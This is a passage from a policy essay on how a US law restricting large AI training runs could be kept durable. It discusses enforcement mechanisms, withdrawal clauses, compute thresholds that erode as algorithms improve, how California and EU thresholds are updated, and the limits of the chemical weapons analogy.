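Congress could also borrow from the False Claims Act, under which a private person sues on the government's behalf over fraud and keeps a share of the money recovered. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that such a person has standing because the law in effect assigns them part of the government's claim. An engineer who knew about an illegal training run could then sue, and would have a financial reason to. But the government can usually have these cases dismissed, and some judges doubt that they are constitutional.

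A president could also pardon developers who broke the ban, even before anyone charged them. A pardon would remove the threat of prosecution under the next administration, a threat that may keep some companies cautious about the bird and bribery laws. Presidential pardons do not cover state crimes, so a drafter worried about a hostile president should state in the act that it leaves room for state laws.

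Developers would probably ask for the opposite, a single national rule that displaces the states. Congress should be wary of agreeing to this, because if a president later stopped enforcing the federal act, it would remain law and still block the states from enforcing their own rules.

### The withdrawal clause

The last clause in the table counters the argument that a court should let the statute lapse along with its purpose. Adding it has no drawback, but it can't stop a later Congress from repealing the act. The main pressure for repeal would come from legislators who had accepted limits only because China had.

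A drafter could try to keep those legislators' support by having the act suspend the limits if a rival country breaks them. But if the Secretary could suspend the limits by finding that a Chinese company trained a model above 10^24 operations, a president who wanted to end them would need only a cooperative Secretary and some ambiguous intelligence. Requiring an act of Congress, perhaps with a guaranteed vote, would be safer. But if the guarantee removed the filibuster, which is the act's best protection, the Senate could vote to end the limits with only fifty-one votes.

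Congress could also write the draft treaty's exit terms into the statute, so that American law would require officials to remove or disable large clusters during the notice year. This requirement is meant to make withdrawal very expensive. It would not last long politically, because a president who had decided to leave would first ask Congress to repeal it, and few members would vote to send American chips abroad while a rival kept its own.

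### How a threshold can stop binding

All these clauses assume that 10^24 operations goes on meaning roughly the same thing. It does not. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year as methods improve. On that assumption, a model that takes 10^24 operations when Congress passes the act would need much less a few years later:

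| Years after the act | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

A little over four years after the act, a developer could train that model below the licensing threshold, on a cluster too small to require registration. This could happen without Congress repealing anything or officials breaching any duty.

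Something similar has already happened to the state laws. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post quoting the announcement, adds that the figure includes training after a model's initial run. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

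California's definition also counts the later training, so the two figures are comparable. A model that used fewer than 10^26 operations in total is not a "frontier model" under the law. Anthropic would still be a "frontier developer" if it had trained even one model above that threshold, but most of its duties concern only the models above it. It would not have to publish a transparency report for a smaller Claude model, and developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving one. The whistleblower protections are broader and cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models.

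New York's legislature also set the threshold at 10^26 when it passed the RAISE Act in 2025, so its law could have the same gap. The European threshold of 10^25 would cover more of these models, though how many is unclear from Kaplan's disclosure.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

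In October 2025, the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of the opposite problem, that more models could exceed the law's threshold of 10^26 operations as computing became cheaper, which would bring more developers under the law. More companies can train above that threshold while some of the most capable models stay below it.

backslashN thinks the disclosure is really bad news for treaties that rely on checking computing power. That seems right about the direction but too gloomy about today. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls outside California's law, but it is fifty times over the limit in the MIRI draft. Training it in 90 days would take about 6,500 H100s, on the same assumptions as before, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide for long. The disclosure is a stronger argument against setting the number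 at 10^26 and leaving it there.

### Keeping the number up to date

California's legislature considered letting officials change the number but decided against it. An early version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Proposed amendments to an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have given a new state agency a similar power from 2027, according to another Assembly analysis. Under the final law, the state's technology department only makes recommendations, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The law's scope will probably evolve as a result, according to the National Law Review, though legislators would have to vote for any change.

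The AI Act gives the European Commission more freedom. The Commission can adjust the 10^25 threshold to reflect better algorithms, unless the European Parliament or the national governments object, and it can designate a model that falls below the threshold. This makes the law easier to keep current, but it lets a Commission that wants looser rules raise the threshold.

The model act could get most of the benefit without that risk by letting the Secretary lower the thresholds but not raise them. That would still depend on a Secretary who wants to act. Congress could avoid this by writing a fixed schedule into the statute that lowers the licensing threshold each year to a third of the previous year's level, much as it wrote falling caps on refrigerant gases into law. The threshold would then keep falling even if Congress were deadlocked.

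The schedule could easily lower the training limit too far, because nobody knows how fast algorithms will improve in 2030. A limit that falls to a third of its previous level each year would soon cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers might be impossible and would be wrong in any case, which is their main reason for restricting research as well as training. That is a problem for durability, because the training limit depends on the research limit, which is the part courts are most likely to reject.

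Some recent proposals measure a model's performance instead of the computation used to train it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits based on how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Because such a limit measures the result of training, it would account for better algorithms. But it ignores the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems, and a developer learns the score only by doing much of the training.

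Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log how they use all their chips and cap the share that goes to making AI more capable, which falls from 66% to 20% in their example. A cap on a share goes out of date more slowly than a cap on a single run, but a statute would have to define research that makes AI more capable, and companies would have a strong incentive to relabel it. Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough for this, and that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

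### Where the chemical weapons comparison breaks down

Few companies wanted to sell nerve gas, and the main American chemical trade group supported the treaty that banned it. An AI ban with a threshold of 10^24 operations would outlaw the main work of some of the world's most valuable companies. It would probably meet stronger resistance than the limits on Nvidia's sales to China, which Nvidia campaigned against even though they would have closed off only one market.

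Industry is somewhat divided. Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models, though it wanted wider disclosure rules, not a ban. A freeze on new training would also benefit some companies, because they could go on selling their existing models without fear of a better one. Policy feedback would still probably work against the ban in its early years, when every developer would be losing money and few businesses would have organised themselves around the limits. This might change if the ban survived for a decade.

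Reciprocity is a bigger problem. A country that gives up chemical weapons when others do not loses little, because its army can rely on other weapons. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That would give senators who had backed the limits a strong reason to drop them after a withdrawal.

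One reply is that restraint is worthwhile even for a country acting alone if superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it. That follows from the premise, but someone who accepts it might still conclude that six months is too little to justify restraint. A more practical reply is to separate the clauses. A chip registry, incident reports and whistleblower protection help a government understand its own industry whatever China does. Congress could put those in one act and the training ban in another, so that repealing the ban would leave the other measures in force.

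Licensing also depends more on the executive than a simple ban on making a poison does, because officials have to judge each application and the president appoints the people who lead them. In recent years the Supreme Court has cut back Congress's power to protect some agency heads from dismissal. The default in the model act is a better safeguard than that protection because developers lose out when the agency fails to act, but it does not help if officials are eager to approve applications.

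Finally, even a short lapse in enforcing AI rules could do permanent damage. If the government stopped enforcing the chemical weapons ban for six months, a company that wanted to make the weapons would first have to build a plant, and a later government could destroy its stockpile. An AI developer with enough chips, however, could finish a large training run in 90 days, half the length of the pause that President Trump ordered in bribery cases. Once copies of the model had spread, no later government could be sure of deleting them all.

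One technical answer to this, which Scher and colleagues mention, is for manufacturers to build locks into new AI chips so that the chips work only while several countries keep approving them. If one country left the treaty, the others could shut down its chips just by withholding approval, however the president's lawyers interpreted the statute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years for developing chip controls that could withstand a capable government.
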